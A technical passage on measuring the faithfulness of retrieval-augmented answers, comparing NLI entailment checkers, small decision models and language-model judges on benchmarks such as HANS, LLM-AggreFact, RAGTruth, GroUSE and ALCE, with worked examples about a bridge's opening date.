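Bespoke Labs released a seven-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck in 2024. It was trained on 35,000 examples, as many as the best earlier version, but with new synthetic data written by Llama 3.1 405B. It accepts up to 32,000 tokens, or dozens of pages, so most passages no longer need to be split. The company still tells users to split answers into sentences. The model processes more than 500 documents a minute on one graphics card, and Bespoke Labs' documentation reports a score of 77.4% on LLM-AggreFact, which by then had eleven data sets.

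*ThinknCheck* (2026) trains a compact checker to write a few sentences of reasoning, which a reader can inspect, before it answers YES or NO. A YES or NO verdict needs no threshold (step 6), but it doesn't show whether the decision was narrow or confident.

Most of the leading checkers in late 2026 are "decision models". TypeSafe released the first well-known one, Jev, on September 15, 2026. A developer supplies the text and a list of allowed answers, and the model returns one of them with a probability, without writing any text. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO*, Jev can also estimate the probability that a statement is true, and TypeSafe trains it so that its probabilities match how often it is right. If the training succeeds, a threshold of 0.8 accepts only statements that are at least 80% likely to be true, whereas the same threshold has no such clear meaning with most NLI models.

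Competitors followed within weeks. Le Fil IA's *20 alternatives à Jev* (2026) gives the prices below, and Hobbs and Hinson give the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard scores as of mid-November.

| Model | Maker | Parameters | Balanced accuracy | Price per million input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nimble-v4-max | Bespoke Labs | 27 billion | 79.5 | not listed |
| Clef | Cloudflare | 27 billion | 79.0 | $0.24 |
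| Decider | Perplexity | 27 billion | 78.7 | $0.02 |
| Jev | TypeSafe | not published | 78.7 | $0.042 |
| nimble-v4 | Bespoke Labs | 9 billion | 77.8 | not listed |

GauntletScore reached 79.51% on the same test, with a 95% confidence interval about two points wide. Other models on the leaderboard probably have similar uncertainty, so the order of the top four is weak evidence of which is better. The best is only about two points ahead of the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck from 2024. These scores are averages, and results vary widely between data sets. For example, nimble-v4-max scores 90.5% on RAGTruth but 60.4% on ExpertQA, which contains questions written by specialists.

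*Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared Jev with GPT-6 Astra, a general language model from OpenAI, on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. The two differed far more in cost than in accuracy. Balanced accuracy was 73.3% for Jev and 73.8% for GPT-6 Astra, a gap too small to tell them apart on so few claims, although Jev wrongly accepted more of the unsupported ones. Checking a thousand claims cost about $0.05 with Jev and $8.93 with GPT-6 Astra.

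The difference in cost adds up because a single answer can require many checks. Tang and colleagues give the example of biographies of 110 to 150 words that contain 26 to 41 facts each. Checking every fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 entailment scores. If each check cost the same as in the test by Do Rosario and Atef, checking one biography would cost a cent or less with Jev and between $1.16 and $1.83 with GPT-6 Astra.

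## Where entailment models err, and whether language model judges do better

K-Precision gives answer (c) a perfect score even though its date, "1871", is wrong. An entailment check should reject the answer, but many NLI models have learned to treat shared words as a sign of entailment and can make the same mistake as K-Precision's word count.

### Shared words mistaken for entailment

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set called HANS, in which every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. They generated 30,000 sentence pairs from templates. In half of the pairs the hypothesis follows from the premise, and in the other half it doesn't. The pairs test for three shortcuts that a model might use instead of working out what the sentences mean:

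| Shortcut | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any hypothesis made from the premise's words | "The doctor was paid by the actor." | "The doctor paid the actor." |
| Accept any unbroken stretch of the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced." | "The actor danced." |
| Accept any complete clause or phrase from the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." | "The artist slept." |

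Four models trained on MNLI accepted nearly all the hypotheses that follow from the premise. In most cases they rejected fewer than 10% of those that don't, where guessing would reject half. BERT, then a leading encoder, never rejected a hypothesis that swapped subject and object, such as "The lawyer called the judge" for "The judge called the lawyer". MNLI has few examples that would correct this error. Accepting every hypothesis made only of words from the premise gives the right label for 2,158 examples and the wrong one for 261.

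The weakness also varies between copies of one model. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019), retrained copies of BERT scored similarly on MNLI, but their accuracy on HANS pairs with rearranged words ranged from 5% to 55%. *UNMASK* (2026) reports that the standard version of BERT scores 84.6% on MNLI and 9.5% on the rearranged pairs, so anyone who uses such a model today still faces the problem.

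Larger models perform better, but still not well. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (2023) reports results for DeBERTa-v3-large, a later encoder, trained on Bowman and colleagues' photo captions. Its accuracy was 92.2% on captions and 71.2% on the HANS pairs that test the third shortcut.

HANS probably exaggerates how often entailment models mistake shared words for entailment in ordinary text. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022), models trained on MNLI were right on 56.2% of the HANS pairs without entailment, but on 93.6% of MNLI's own pairs without entailment in which more than 80% of the words matched. HANS uses grammar that is rare in MNLI, such as the passive, so some of the errors may come from unfamiliar sentences rather than shared words.

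A more detailed picture comes from Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*. They sorted the caption pairs by the share of the hypothesis's words that occur in the premise. This is the K-Precision formula, with a hypothesis and a premise in place of an answer and a passage. The results below are for RoBERTa, trained on MNLI:

| Hypothesis words found in the premise | Accuracy where the hypothesis follows | Accuracy where it does not |
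|---|---|---|
| All | 99.7% | 17.6% |
| 80% or more, but not all | 95.9% | 92.7% |
| 40% to 60% | 85.8% | 90.2% |
| Under 20%, but not zero | 68.6% | 96.0% |
| None | 77.2% | 93.6% |

RoBERTa accepted far too many hypotheses that did not follow from the premise, but only when every word in the hypothesis also appeared in the premise. A single new word often prevented the error. The opposite bias affected many more pairs. As the wording moved away from the premise, RoBERTa rejected more hypotheses that did follow. For example, one caption describes several young people playing poker at a table. The hypothesis has "youthful human beings" around "a flat surface" playing a card game, which is odd English but follows from the caption.

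Training methods meant to remove the first bias did not help with the second. One of them raised BERT's accuracy on the half of HANS without entailment from 29.3% to 62.2%, but lowered it on the half with entailment from 98.5% to 71.6%.

An NLI model with both of these biases makes the same mistakes as K-Precision. It scores wrong answers too high when they are made from the passage's words, like (c), and faithful answers too low when they use new words. The two scores would then agree on a wrong verdict, and an evaluator who took the agreement as confirmation would be more confident in it.

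Newer checkers are still biased by word overlap between the claim and the document. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) tested two of the original MiniCheck models, the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck from Bespoke Labs, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo on LLM-AggreFact, grouping claims by the share of their two-word sequences that also appeared in the document. For summaries and long answers, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims that copied the most. They also wrongly rejected supported claims more often when those claims copied the least. Using GPT-4 Turbo, a general language model, as a judge instead of a trained checker did not remove the bias.

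The same influence shows up in embeddings, which some versions of K-Precision use in place of exact words. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, compared a sentence with a paraphrase and with a sentence of similar wording but different meaning. Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 often placed the sentence with similar wording closer than the paraphrase. Embedding models trained to compare meanings did well when only a name had changed, but struggled when a colour, a size or who did what to whom had changed. These results measure similarity, so they don't show how often the same models would give a wrong entailment verdict.

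### Dates, numbers and negation

As a full statement, answer (c) is "The Halden Bridge was opened in 1871". All its words are in the passage, which puts it in the top row of the RoBERTa table. The captions in that test are mostly about people and everyday scenes, so 17.6% isn't an error rate for dates. But a date or number taken from the wrong part of a passage always produces this kind of overlap, and there are many chances to make that mistake in a passage full of figures.

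Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, test current judges on errors that include changed figures. For example, one original passage reports a 48% rise in attendance at women's professional basketball games, and an answer gives 35%. Of the 275 items, 56 have a changed number, 31 have a changed date or time, and the rest have other changes, such as a different name or cause. Given the original passages, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash caught 84.6% of the answers that simply repeated the false claim.

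Negation can make a checker accept unsupported claims or reject supported ones. The passage contains all but one word of (e), "It was not opened in 1932", so a model that relies on word overlap may accept it. Other models learn to treat "not" as a sign of contradiction, because crowdworkers often used it when writing contradictions. Such a model would get (e) right for the wrong reason and would wrongly reject "The bridge was not opened until 1932", which follows from the passage.

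The 2023 robustness study found that T5-11B, trained on captions, fell from 92.1% on ordinary pairs to 74.4% on pairs that test negation. *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (2025) used negation to reword summaries, aiming to keep their meaning. An NLI model labelled these rewrites as contradictions more often than other kinds of rewrites. The paper warns against treating those labels as proof of error, because a negation may make sense only with the next clause or sentence.

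Language model judges catch plain negations more reliably than subtle errors. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight judges on whether cited sources supported statements, some of which contained deliberate errors. The judges rejected nearly all the negated statements and about 86% of those with the subtlest changes, such as crediting a finding to the wrong person or giving only part of the truth. They wrongly rejected citations that supported the statement more often than they accepted ones that didn't.

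### Support spread over a long passage

Checking an answer that gives the ferry 61 years of service requires dates from two sentences. Splitting a long document can put such facts in different pieces. To measure the effect, Godbole and Jia ran the seven-billion-parameter checker on documents of more than 500 words, first whole and then in pieces of about 500 tokens. It accepted claims 6% less often on average when the documents were split. Where a claim shared words with several pieces, more than 10% of the verdicts changed from supported to unsupported in 8 of 11 data sets. Fewer than 5% changed the other way.

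Longer passages also cause trouble for detectors that read everything at once. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, introduced TRIVIA+, a set of 3,224 human-labelled answers with passages of up to 94,000 characters. They tested a language model judge, a Mistral 7B model trained on labelled answers, and SelfCheckGPT, which generates several more answers and uses an NLI model to check whether they agree with the first. F1 in the table combines the share of flagged answers that are unfaithful with the share of unfaithful answers that the detector flags, so it is a different measure from token F1.

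| Detector | Under 1,000 characters | 1,000 to 5,000 | Over 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 0.712 | 0.722 | 0.621 |
| The same judge with three examples | 0.711 | 0.732 | 0.594 |
| Trained Mistral 7B | 0.725 | 0.702 | 0.504 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.508 |

Every detector's F1 score was lower on the longest passages than on the shortest, by between 0.09 and 0.23. The plain judge's score fell the least and was the highest on long passages. Length may not fully explain the drop, because TRIVIA+ combines several question sets whose passages differ in subject as well as length. F1 also changes with the share of unfaithful answers in each length group.

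### What the checker already knows

A checker may accept a statement because it has memorized that statement as true, even if the premise is unrelated. *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) tested this by replacing each premise with a random one. For example, a model given the bridge passage as its premise should never label "Paris is the capital of France" as entailed. The language models in the study made this kind of error more often when they had memorized the hypothesis as true.

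This error is a particular problem in a test of faithfulness because it affects the answers that a model recalled from training. If King Haakon VII really did open the bridge and the checker had learned this too, it could accept (d) even though the passage never mentions him.

Judges that compare an answer with a reference have a similar weakness. In *Judging Against the Reference* (2026), researchers swapped the reference answers and asked judges to mark by the new ones. The judges became less accurate when the new reference conflicted with what they had learned. When it agreed with their knowledge, they marked almost as accurately as with the original references, so they had understood the task. *Task Matters* (2025) describes the same tendency in GPT-4o, based on a hand check of 50 answers. It suggests that stronger models may be worse, because GPT-5.2 had particular trouble with conflicting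 information, but GPT-5.2 was answering questions, not judging answers.

### An entailment score for clinical-trial summaries

Williams (2026), in *Faithful by Design*, used an entailment score to evaluate summaries of clinical trials, where mistakes could do real harm. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarised 200 trials for healthcare providers, patients and insurers, which made 1,800 summaries. A small NLI model, DeBERTa-v3-small, compared each sentence of a summary with the whole trial record, and the summary's score was the average entailment score of its sentences.

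One annotator then rated 51 summaries from 1 to 3 on six aspects of faithfulness. The average entailment score, the best of three NLI scores, had a correlation of 0.30 with the combined rating (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.53). The summaries did worst on unsupported claims, with an average rating of 1.55. The score did not help detect this most common fault, since its correlation with the ratings for that aspect was -0.06, effectively zero.

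According to Williams, a plausible claim can get a high entailment score as long as it doesn't contradict the record. Such claims should be labeled neutral in NLI, so scoring them as entailed is a model error that a better checker could avoid.

The way Williams ran the check probably contributed to the poor result. The average scores for the three models' summaries were only 0.16, 0.17 and 0.25, so the checker gave low scores to most sentences, presumably including many that the record supported. Laban and colleagues found that a model trained only on MNLI does much better when the document is split into sentences. Averaging can also hide one unsupported sentence among several supported ones. The result is good evidence against this set-up, but 51 summaries and one annotator are too few to settle how well entailment checks work on medical text.

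The weak correlation also casts doubt on the study's main finding. Adding research abstracts to the prompt raised the average entailment score by 0.0125, a statistically significant change over 1,800 pairs of summaries. But such a small increase in a score only weakly correlated with unsupported claims doesn't show that the summaries contained fewer of them.

### Judges compared with trained detectors

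The simplest alternative to an NLI model is a language model judge, which needs only a prompt containing the passage, the answer and an instruction to look for unsupported content. Niu and colleagues had found in RAGTruth that trained detectors beat such judges. Chen and colleagues' TRIVIA+ results are closer. These are the F1 scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge and of Mistral 7B after training on each data set:

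| Data set | Origin of the errors | Judge | Trained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | GPT-3.5 Turbo, told to write wrong answers | 0.825 | 0.996 |
| RAGTruth, question answering | six models' ordinary answers | 0.617 | 0.671 |
| TRIVIA+ | three models' ordinary answers | 0.694 | 0.663 |

The trained detector is nearly perfect on errors that a model wrote on request, but much weaker on natural ones. Deliberate errors seem to have a recognisable style, so a detector can learn to spot them without checking the passage carefully. A 99% score on such a test is therefore very weak evidence of how well the detector works on ordinary answers.

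Neither method is clearly better at detecting natural errors. The judge does better on one set and the trained detector on the other, and each misses many errors or flags many good answers. Mistakes in the human labels may explain some of the shortfall. Single annotators were right only about 77% of the time in a check during training, so Chen and colleagues collected up to six labels for each sentence.

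They also show why another language model shouldn't supply the labels. When they used labels from a language model instead of people, the F1 of the judge with three examples rose from 0.692 to 0.929. The score rose because the judge was making many of the same mistakes as the model that wrote the labels, not because the judge had improved.

Results on older models' answers may also overstate how well today's judges perform. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026) tested models that turn lists of facts into sentences, with a DeepSeek model and a GLM model as judges. In a hand-checked sample, the older T5 made 14 unfaithful statements, and each judge caught 11 of them. Nemotron 3 Ultra, a recent model, made nine, of which one judge caught one and the other caught none. These numbers are small, but they suggest that newer models' errors are harder to notice. RAGTruth's answers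 all come from 2023 models, so it can't be used to test whether a judge would catch newer models' errors.

### Whether a judge misses its own model's errors

If the same model writes and judges an answer, it might be lenient with itself. A simple comparison of scores can't show this, because a model may rate its own answers highly when they really are better. Selvam and Ghosh avoided the problem by getting several verdicts on the same answer:

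1. They changed one important fact wherever it occurred in a question's passages, such as the 48% rise in attendance, which became 35%.
2. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash answered from the changed passages. Just under half of the answers simply repeated the false claim.
3. The same three models judged every answer against the original passages, without knowing about the change.

Three models judged each answer, including the one that wrote it. The model that wrote the answer caught the planted errors 0.5 percentage points less often than the other two did, with a confidence interval from 2.7 points less to 1.7 points more. Any general leniency of models toward their own answers must therefore be small in this test.

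The results look less even when separated by model. Gemini caught 6.0 percentage points more of the errors in its own answers than the other judges did, while GPT and Grok caught 3.8 and 3.7 points fewer in theirs. But Gemini was the strictest judge overall. It caught 86.4% of the errors in GPT's answers, compared with about 78% for the other two. Averaging over all three models largely cancels out these differences in strictness.

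The planted errors came from the passages, so the experiment did not test the important case where a model writes something false that it learned in training. A judge built on the same model may accept the claim because it learned the same thing. In this experiment, anything the judge had learned in training was more likely to help it detect the false claim.

The researchers also examined 25 cases where a judge rejected an answer that avoided the planted error. None was a clear mistake by the judge. In 22 cases the answer contained another real error, in two the automatic label was wrong, and one case was unclear. For example, one answer linked a new accounting rule to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, but the passage credited a different body. An evaluator who plants one error in each answer can therefore underestimate a judge by counting the other errors it finds as false alarms.

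### Testing a judge with unit cases

An overall accuracy figure doesn't show which errors a judge misses. *GroUSE* (Muller, Loison and colleagues, 2024) tests judges the way programmers unit-test software, by checking them on inputs whose correct output is known. It has 144 cases, with 16 variations on each of nine questions. In one variation, the answer distorts a fact, and the judge must mark it as unfaithful. In another, the passage contains absurd information, and the judge must accept an answer that repeats it, which tests whether the judge is relying on its own knowledge.

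The cases also cover relevance, completeness and whether the model should have declined to answer. Faithfulness here includes correct citations, so the test is stricter than one that only asks whether the passage supports the answer. These are the percentages of tests passed:

| Judge | All criteria | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 96.2 | 95.5 |
| GPT-4 | 95.0 | 92.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 92.6 | 93.8 |
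| GPT-4o | 85.5 | 92.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 79.2 | 73.6 |
| Prometheus 2 7B, trained as a judge | 52.8 | 38.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, one prompt for all criteria | 39.9 | 56.9 |
| The same Llama 3 8B, trained on GPT-4's judgements | 81.4 | 52.8 |

The last two rows show how a combined score can mislead. Training doubled the small Llama's overall score but lowered its faithfulness score. Someone choosing a faithfulness judge by the first column would have picked a model that was right on barely half of the faithfulness tests.

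GroUSE also gives a reason to be wary of judges whose makers report only a high correlation with GPT-4. Prometheus 2 8x7B's completeness scores had a correlation of 0.62 with GPT-4's, compared with 0.43 for Mixtral 8x7B, the model it was built from. Yet Prometheus passed 25% of the completeness tests, while Mixtral passed 61%. A judge can rank answers in roughly the right order and still give the wrong score to a clearly good or bad one.

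A judge's prompts can cause errors even when the underlying model is strong. RAGAS, a widely used evaluation toolkit, splits an answer into statements and asks a language model to check each one. Using GPT-4, it gave a faithfulness score of 0.75 to an answer about Pluto and Neptune that human annotators had judged fully faithful. DeepEval, a rival toolkit with a similar definition of faithfulness, passed a different set of tests from RAGAS because its prompts were different.

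The judges in GroUSE are now old, but an evaluator can use the method with any model. The bridge answers already make a small test of this kind, in which a judge should accept (a) and (b) and reject (c), (d) and (e). Changing the passage's date to 1941 would also test whether the judge accepts an answer that conflicts with what it learned in training.

### Accuracy, cost and repeatability

By late 2026, the best small checkers match a strong judge in overall accuracy on some tests, at a tiny fraction of the price. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, compared five decision models with GPT-6 Sol, a general language model from OpenAI. On 2,675 responses from RAGTruth, two of the five drew level with it:

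| Model | Balanced accuracy | Unfaithful responses wrongly accepted | Faithful responses wrongly rejected | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's Decider | 82.7% | 31.5% | 3.2% | $0.09 |
| Jev | 82.5% | 20.6% | 14.4% | $0.22 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.7% | 5.9% | 28.8% | $10.97 |

Decider and GPT-6 Sol have nearly identical accuracies but make very different errors. People marked 35% of these responses as unfaithful. At the error rates in the table, Decider would mark about 26% as unfaithful and GPT-6 Sol about 52%. Decider would suit someone who wants few false alarms. GPT-6 Sol would be the better choice for screening medical answers, if people can review the many faithful answers it rejects.

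Clef, another decision model, did worse, with a balanced accuracy of 68.2%, even though its score on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard is close to Decider's. Outside faithfulness, GPT-6 Sol was also 4 to 8 points better than the best decision model at finding responses that contradicted themselves or ignored instructions.

Paying more for a general language model doesn't reliably improve the verdicts either. Among the eight judges in the citation study, the most expensive cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, and price did not predict accuracy.

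Two checkers can work better together when they make different errors. Liu and colleagues had Decider judge each response, then passed those judged with the lowest confidence to Jev. Balanced accuracy rose to 84.6%, about two points above GPT-6 Sol, at no more than 3.3% of GPT-6 Sol's cost. They chose the share to pass on using the same responses, so the figure is slightly optimistic, but a check with separate responses lowered it by at most half a point. Do Rosario and Atef tried a similar arrangement with Jev and GPT-6 Astra. According to Hobbs and Hinson's summary of their results, it improved cost more than accuracy.

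Passing on uncertain cases works only if a model's confidence indicates how likely it is to be right. GPT-6 Sol's confidence was not very useful for this. Across all the error types that Liu and colleagues tested, it reported at least 90% confidence in 88% of its verdicts, including 69% of the wrong ones. Most of the decision models were less overconfident, but they also made some errors with high confidence.

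Privacy can rule out an outside language model judge, however accurate it is. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a system for research groups that must keep their documents on their own computers, so it uses a small MiniCheck model instead. Its developers first tested the checker on 120 RAGTruth responses. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of good and bad answers, it scored 0.95 on question answering but only 0.71 and 0.72 on the other two kinds of text, so they treat it as validated only for question answering.

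A downloaded checker also stays the same until someone replaces it, so an evaluator can use it to rescore old answers years later. The provider of a hosted judge or decision model may update or withdraw it. A newer version isn't always better with existing prompts. For example, GPT-4o passed about 10 percentage points fewer of the GroUSE tests than GPT-4, although the two were equal on faithfulness.

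The same judge model can give different verdicts on a claim when the passages are reordered. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) had a judge with nine billion parameters check 300 claims, first once and then five times with the passages in different orders. The single check was right on 186 claims and a majority vote of the five on 196, a small gain for five times as many checks. All five checks agreed on only 200 claims.

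The choice of judge can change the conclusion of a comparison. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) compared two models, one of them Claude Haiku 4.5, on questions that the supplied text covered only in part. When Haiku was also the judge, it led by 0.10 on a score for keeping to what the text covered, and the confidence interval just excluded zero. When the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the judge, the difference was -0.02. Sonnet found many more unsupported additions in both models' answers, so Haiku had probably been too lenient in general, not just towards itself.

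The same study ran RAGAS on 20 of the answers, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as its model. RAGAS scored every answer below 1, including the five that the author had found free of unsupported claims. If any score below 1 counts as unfaithful, RAGAS rejected all 20 answers and was right about 15 of them. The study's own judge used the same language model with different instructions and was right about 19.

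## Reading the scores side by side

Evaluators often report overlap with the reference answer and entailment by the passage separately, because they measure different things. A disagreement between the two scores helps locate the fault, which may be in the model, the search component, the test set or the scoring.

The table lists the scores of the five bridge answers. Its last column gives the label that a good NLI model should assign with the passage as premise.

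| Model answer | EM | Token F1 | K-Precision | Expected NLI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) "1932" | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | entailed |
| (b) "The bridge was opened in 1932." | 0 | 0.33 | 1.00 | entailed |
| (c) "1871" | 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | contradicted |
| (d) "It was opened in 1932 by King Haakon VII." | 0 | 0.20 | 0.67 | neutral |
| (e) "It was not opened in 1932." | 0 | 0.29 | 0.83 | contradicted |

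Any single column would be misleading. EM is 0 for the correct sentence (b), token F1 is nearly the same for (b) and its denial, and K-Precision is high for (c) despite the wrong date. The NLI labels separate the faithful answers from the unfaithful ones, but the answer "It was designed by Ingrid Moe" would also count as entailed, and only its token F1 of 0 would show that it is off-topic.

Comparing the columns also helps identify the kind of error. In (c), full K-Precision with a contradiction label suggests that the model took a date from the wrong part of the passage. In (d), the neutral label and lower K-Precision suggest that the model added material. The low F1 in (b) does not indicate an error, because the passage entails the answer and the answer contains the reference.

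### Four patterns and their causes

If the evaluator sets a threshold for each score, every answer falls into one of four groups.

| Overlap with reference | Entailment by passage | Possible causes | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | right and supported; an error that passage and reference share; a recalled answer that the passage happens to support | look the fact up elsewhere; ask again without the passage |
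| high | low | recall from memory; a passage that lacks the answer; an unsupported addition to a right answer; an NLI error | search the passage for the reference answer and read the sentences around it |
| low | high | a wordy right answer; a faithful report of a wrong or irrelevant passage; an incomplete reference; an incomplete or off-topic answer | compute token recall; test whether the passage entails the reference |
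| low | low | a wrong answer; a refusal; a right answer recalled in words that the reference list lacks | set refusals aside; have a person or a language model judge correctness |

High overlap with the reference answer but low entailment is expected when a model answers from memory and the passage lacks the answer. Both conditions are usually present, because if the passage contained the answer, entailment would be high even if the model had answered from memory. The evaluator can check by searching the passage for the reference answer and its aliases. If none of them appears, the search component probably failed to find the right text, and the model knew or guessed the answer.

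If one does occur, someone has to read the sentence around it. If that sentence supports the answer, the NLI model was wrong, perhaps because the evaluator split the passage in a bad place or turned the answer into a faulty statement. If the sentence is about something else, such as another bridge that opened in 1932, the low score was correct.

Asking the question again without the passage shows whether the model could have answered from memory. *Trust or Abstain?* (2026) does this for a whole test set and sorts the questions by whether the model is right only with the passage, only without it, both times or neither time. Where the model is right only with the passage, the passage almost certainly supplied the answer. Where it is right both times, the comparison doesn't show whether it used the passage or its memory.

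When overlap is low but entailment is high, the quickest check is token recall. Recall is 1 for (b), which means that (b) contains every word of the reference and is a right answer with too many extra words. If the answer lacks the reference words, the evaluator can test whether the passage entails the reference. If it doesn't, the passage may be wrong or irrelevant, or the reference may be out of date. If the passage supports both the reference and the model's answer, this suggests that the question has several right answers or that the model answered a different question. The evaluator has to read the question to tell which.

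The choice of overlap measure changes which group an answer falls into. With token F1 and a threshold of 0.5, answer (d) scores low on both overlap and entailment and looks simply wrong. With token recall, it moves to the group with high overlap and low entailment, which describes it better, since it has the right date but names a king the evidence doesn't support. But (e) moves there too, although it denies the date. An evaluator who counts the answers in each group should therefore state the overlap measure and the threshold, and read a few answers from each group before deciding what the group means.

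### The same answers with different passages

In *Attributed Question Answering*, Bohnet, Tran and colleagues (2022) designed a test that used both kinds of score. A system received a question from Natural Questions and had to return a short answer and one Wikipedia paragraph that supported it. They computed EM from the answer alone. For 1,000 of the questions, five raters also judged whether the answer was understandable and whether the paragraph fully supported it, and their majority verdict counted. For a third score, AutoAIS, an NLI model with 11 billion parameters accepted an answer if the entailment score was at least 0.5.

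Some systems searched first and wrote the answer from what they found. In others, PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, answered from memory, and a search component then looked for a supporting paragraph. In one, PaLM gave the answer and the address of a Wikipedia page, from which a program picked the paragraph. These are the best systems of each kind and a cheaper one, in per cent:

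| System | EM | AutoAIS | Human rating of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches, then answers | 41.1 | 66.3 | 65.5 |
| Answers from memory, then searches | 49.5 | 53.9 | 55.6 |
| The same with few examples and keyword search | 39.5 | 41.9 | 48.6 |
| Gives answer and page address from memory | 50.1 | 41.5 | 46.0 |

The system with the highest EM had the lowest rating for support. The system that searched before answering ranked third of four on EM, but its paragraphs supported its answers far more often than the others' did.

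A comparison within the first kind of system shows the difference more cleanly. The search component and the training stayed the same, while the number of paragraphs that the system read and the rule for choosing which one to cite changed:

| Paragraphs read | Paragraph cited | EM | Human rating of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | top search result | 41.1 | 65.5 |
| 50 | top search result | 53.3 | 51.0 |
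| 50 | highest result that contains the answer | 53.3 | 63.3 |

Reading 50 paragraphs instead of one raised EM by 12 points, but the top search result was then often not the source of the answer, and support fell by more than 14 points. The last two rows have the same answers and therefore the same EM, so the 12-point rise in support comes only from citing a better paragraph.

Across all the systems, the correlation with the human rating was 0.45 for EM and 0.96 for AutoAIS. AutoAIS correlated much less strongly with the raters on individual questions, so Bohnet and colleagues advise against relying on single verdicts. They see EM's low correlation as a sign of the limits of reference answers. Those limits are only part of the explanation, because even a perfect measure of correctness would correlate imperfectly with support, as the last two rows show.

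Their examples of supported answers that failed EM are all cases of low overlap with high entailment, with three different causes:

- Asked who voices Marge in *The Simpsons*, a system answered "Julie Kavner". The reference was "Julie Deborah Kavner".
- Asked when Clemson last won the national championship, a system answered "2018". The reference, "2016", was out of date.
- Asked where the tea in the Boston Tea Party came from, a system answered "China". The references were "England" and "East India Company".

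Token F1 would give the first answer 0.80 but leave the other two at 0, so only better references would rescue them.

### Citations for longer answers

A longer answer needs a check for each sentence. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a test in which models write several sentences and cite numbered 100-word passages after each one. It has 1,000 questions from each of three sets: ASQA (ambiguous factual questions), QAMPARI (questions that ask for lists) and ELI5 ("how" and "why" questions from Reddit).

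ALCE measures correctness differently for each dataset. For ASQA, it uses the share of the reference's short answers that appear word for word in the response, which is containment match averaged over those answers. For ELI5, a language model extracts three claims from the reference answer, and an NLI model then tests whether the response entails each one.

The same NLI model checks the citations, this time with the cited passages as premise:

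- **Citation recall** is 1 for a sentence if its cited passages, joined together, entail it, and 0 if they don't or if the sentence has no citation.
- **Citation precision** is 1 for a citation if the sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. A citation is irrelevant if its passage alone does not entail the sentence and the other cited passages still do without it.

Suppose that "The bridge was opened in 1932" cites the bridge passage and one about a lighthouse. Citation recall is 1, but the lighthouse passage is irrelevant, so citation precision averages 0.5 across the two. If a sentence about the ferry's 61 years of service cites one passage for the start date and another for the end date, both citations are precise, because removing either would leave the sentence unsupported.

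The rule handles partial support badly because it counts a passage that supports half of a sentence as irrelevant if the other citations cover the whole sentence. Partial support is common. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of unsolved biomedical questions, examined 4,649 citations that three recent models made to real papers. The cited paper fully supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7%, and didn't support it at all in 15.9%. A yes-or-no entailment check has no separate result for partial support, the largest group.

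These are some of the ALCE results on ASQA, in per cent. The last two rows come from a test of whether a system could cheat.

| Response | Answer recall | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 with five passages | 40.4 | 73.6 | 72.5 |
| GPT-4 with five passages | 41.3 | 68.5 | 75.6 |
| GPT-3.5 from memory, citations added afterwards | 38.3 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
| Top search result, copied whole | 35.1 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
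| First two sentences of that result | 18.9 | 98.7 | 98.7 |

Without passages, GPT-3.5 lost only two points of answer recall but 47 points of citation recall. On ELI5, it covered more of the reference claims from memory than with passages (18.6% against 12.0%), but its citation recall fell from 51.1% to 15.5%. An evaluator with only the correctness scores might have concluded that the passages were useless or harmful. Gao and colleagues read some of the responses and found that irrelevant passages had distracted the model in the runs with passages. When it answered from memory, it often wrote correct statements that resembled none of the retrieved passages, which made supporting citations hard to find.

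The copied text has almost perfect citation scores because a passage entails itself. Answer recall helps detect the two-sentence version but hardly the whole passage, which scores only five points below GPT-3.5. The whole passage is easier to detect with a third measure, fluency, which falls from 66.6 to 20.8 because the copied passage is much longer than a human answer. Two scores are therefore not always enough, and it helps to report the average answer length in the table too.

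Systems can also overfit to the entailment score. In one method, GPT-3.5 wrote four responses to each question, and the program kept the one with the highest citation recall. This raised automatic citation recall from 75.3 to 83.9 on the 100 ASQA questions that people also judged. Citation recall as judged by people rose from 74.7 to 79.3, about half as much. Answers chosen using a score therefore need to be evaluated with a different measure.

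### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

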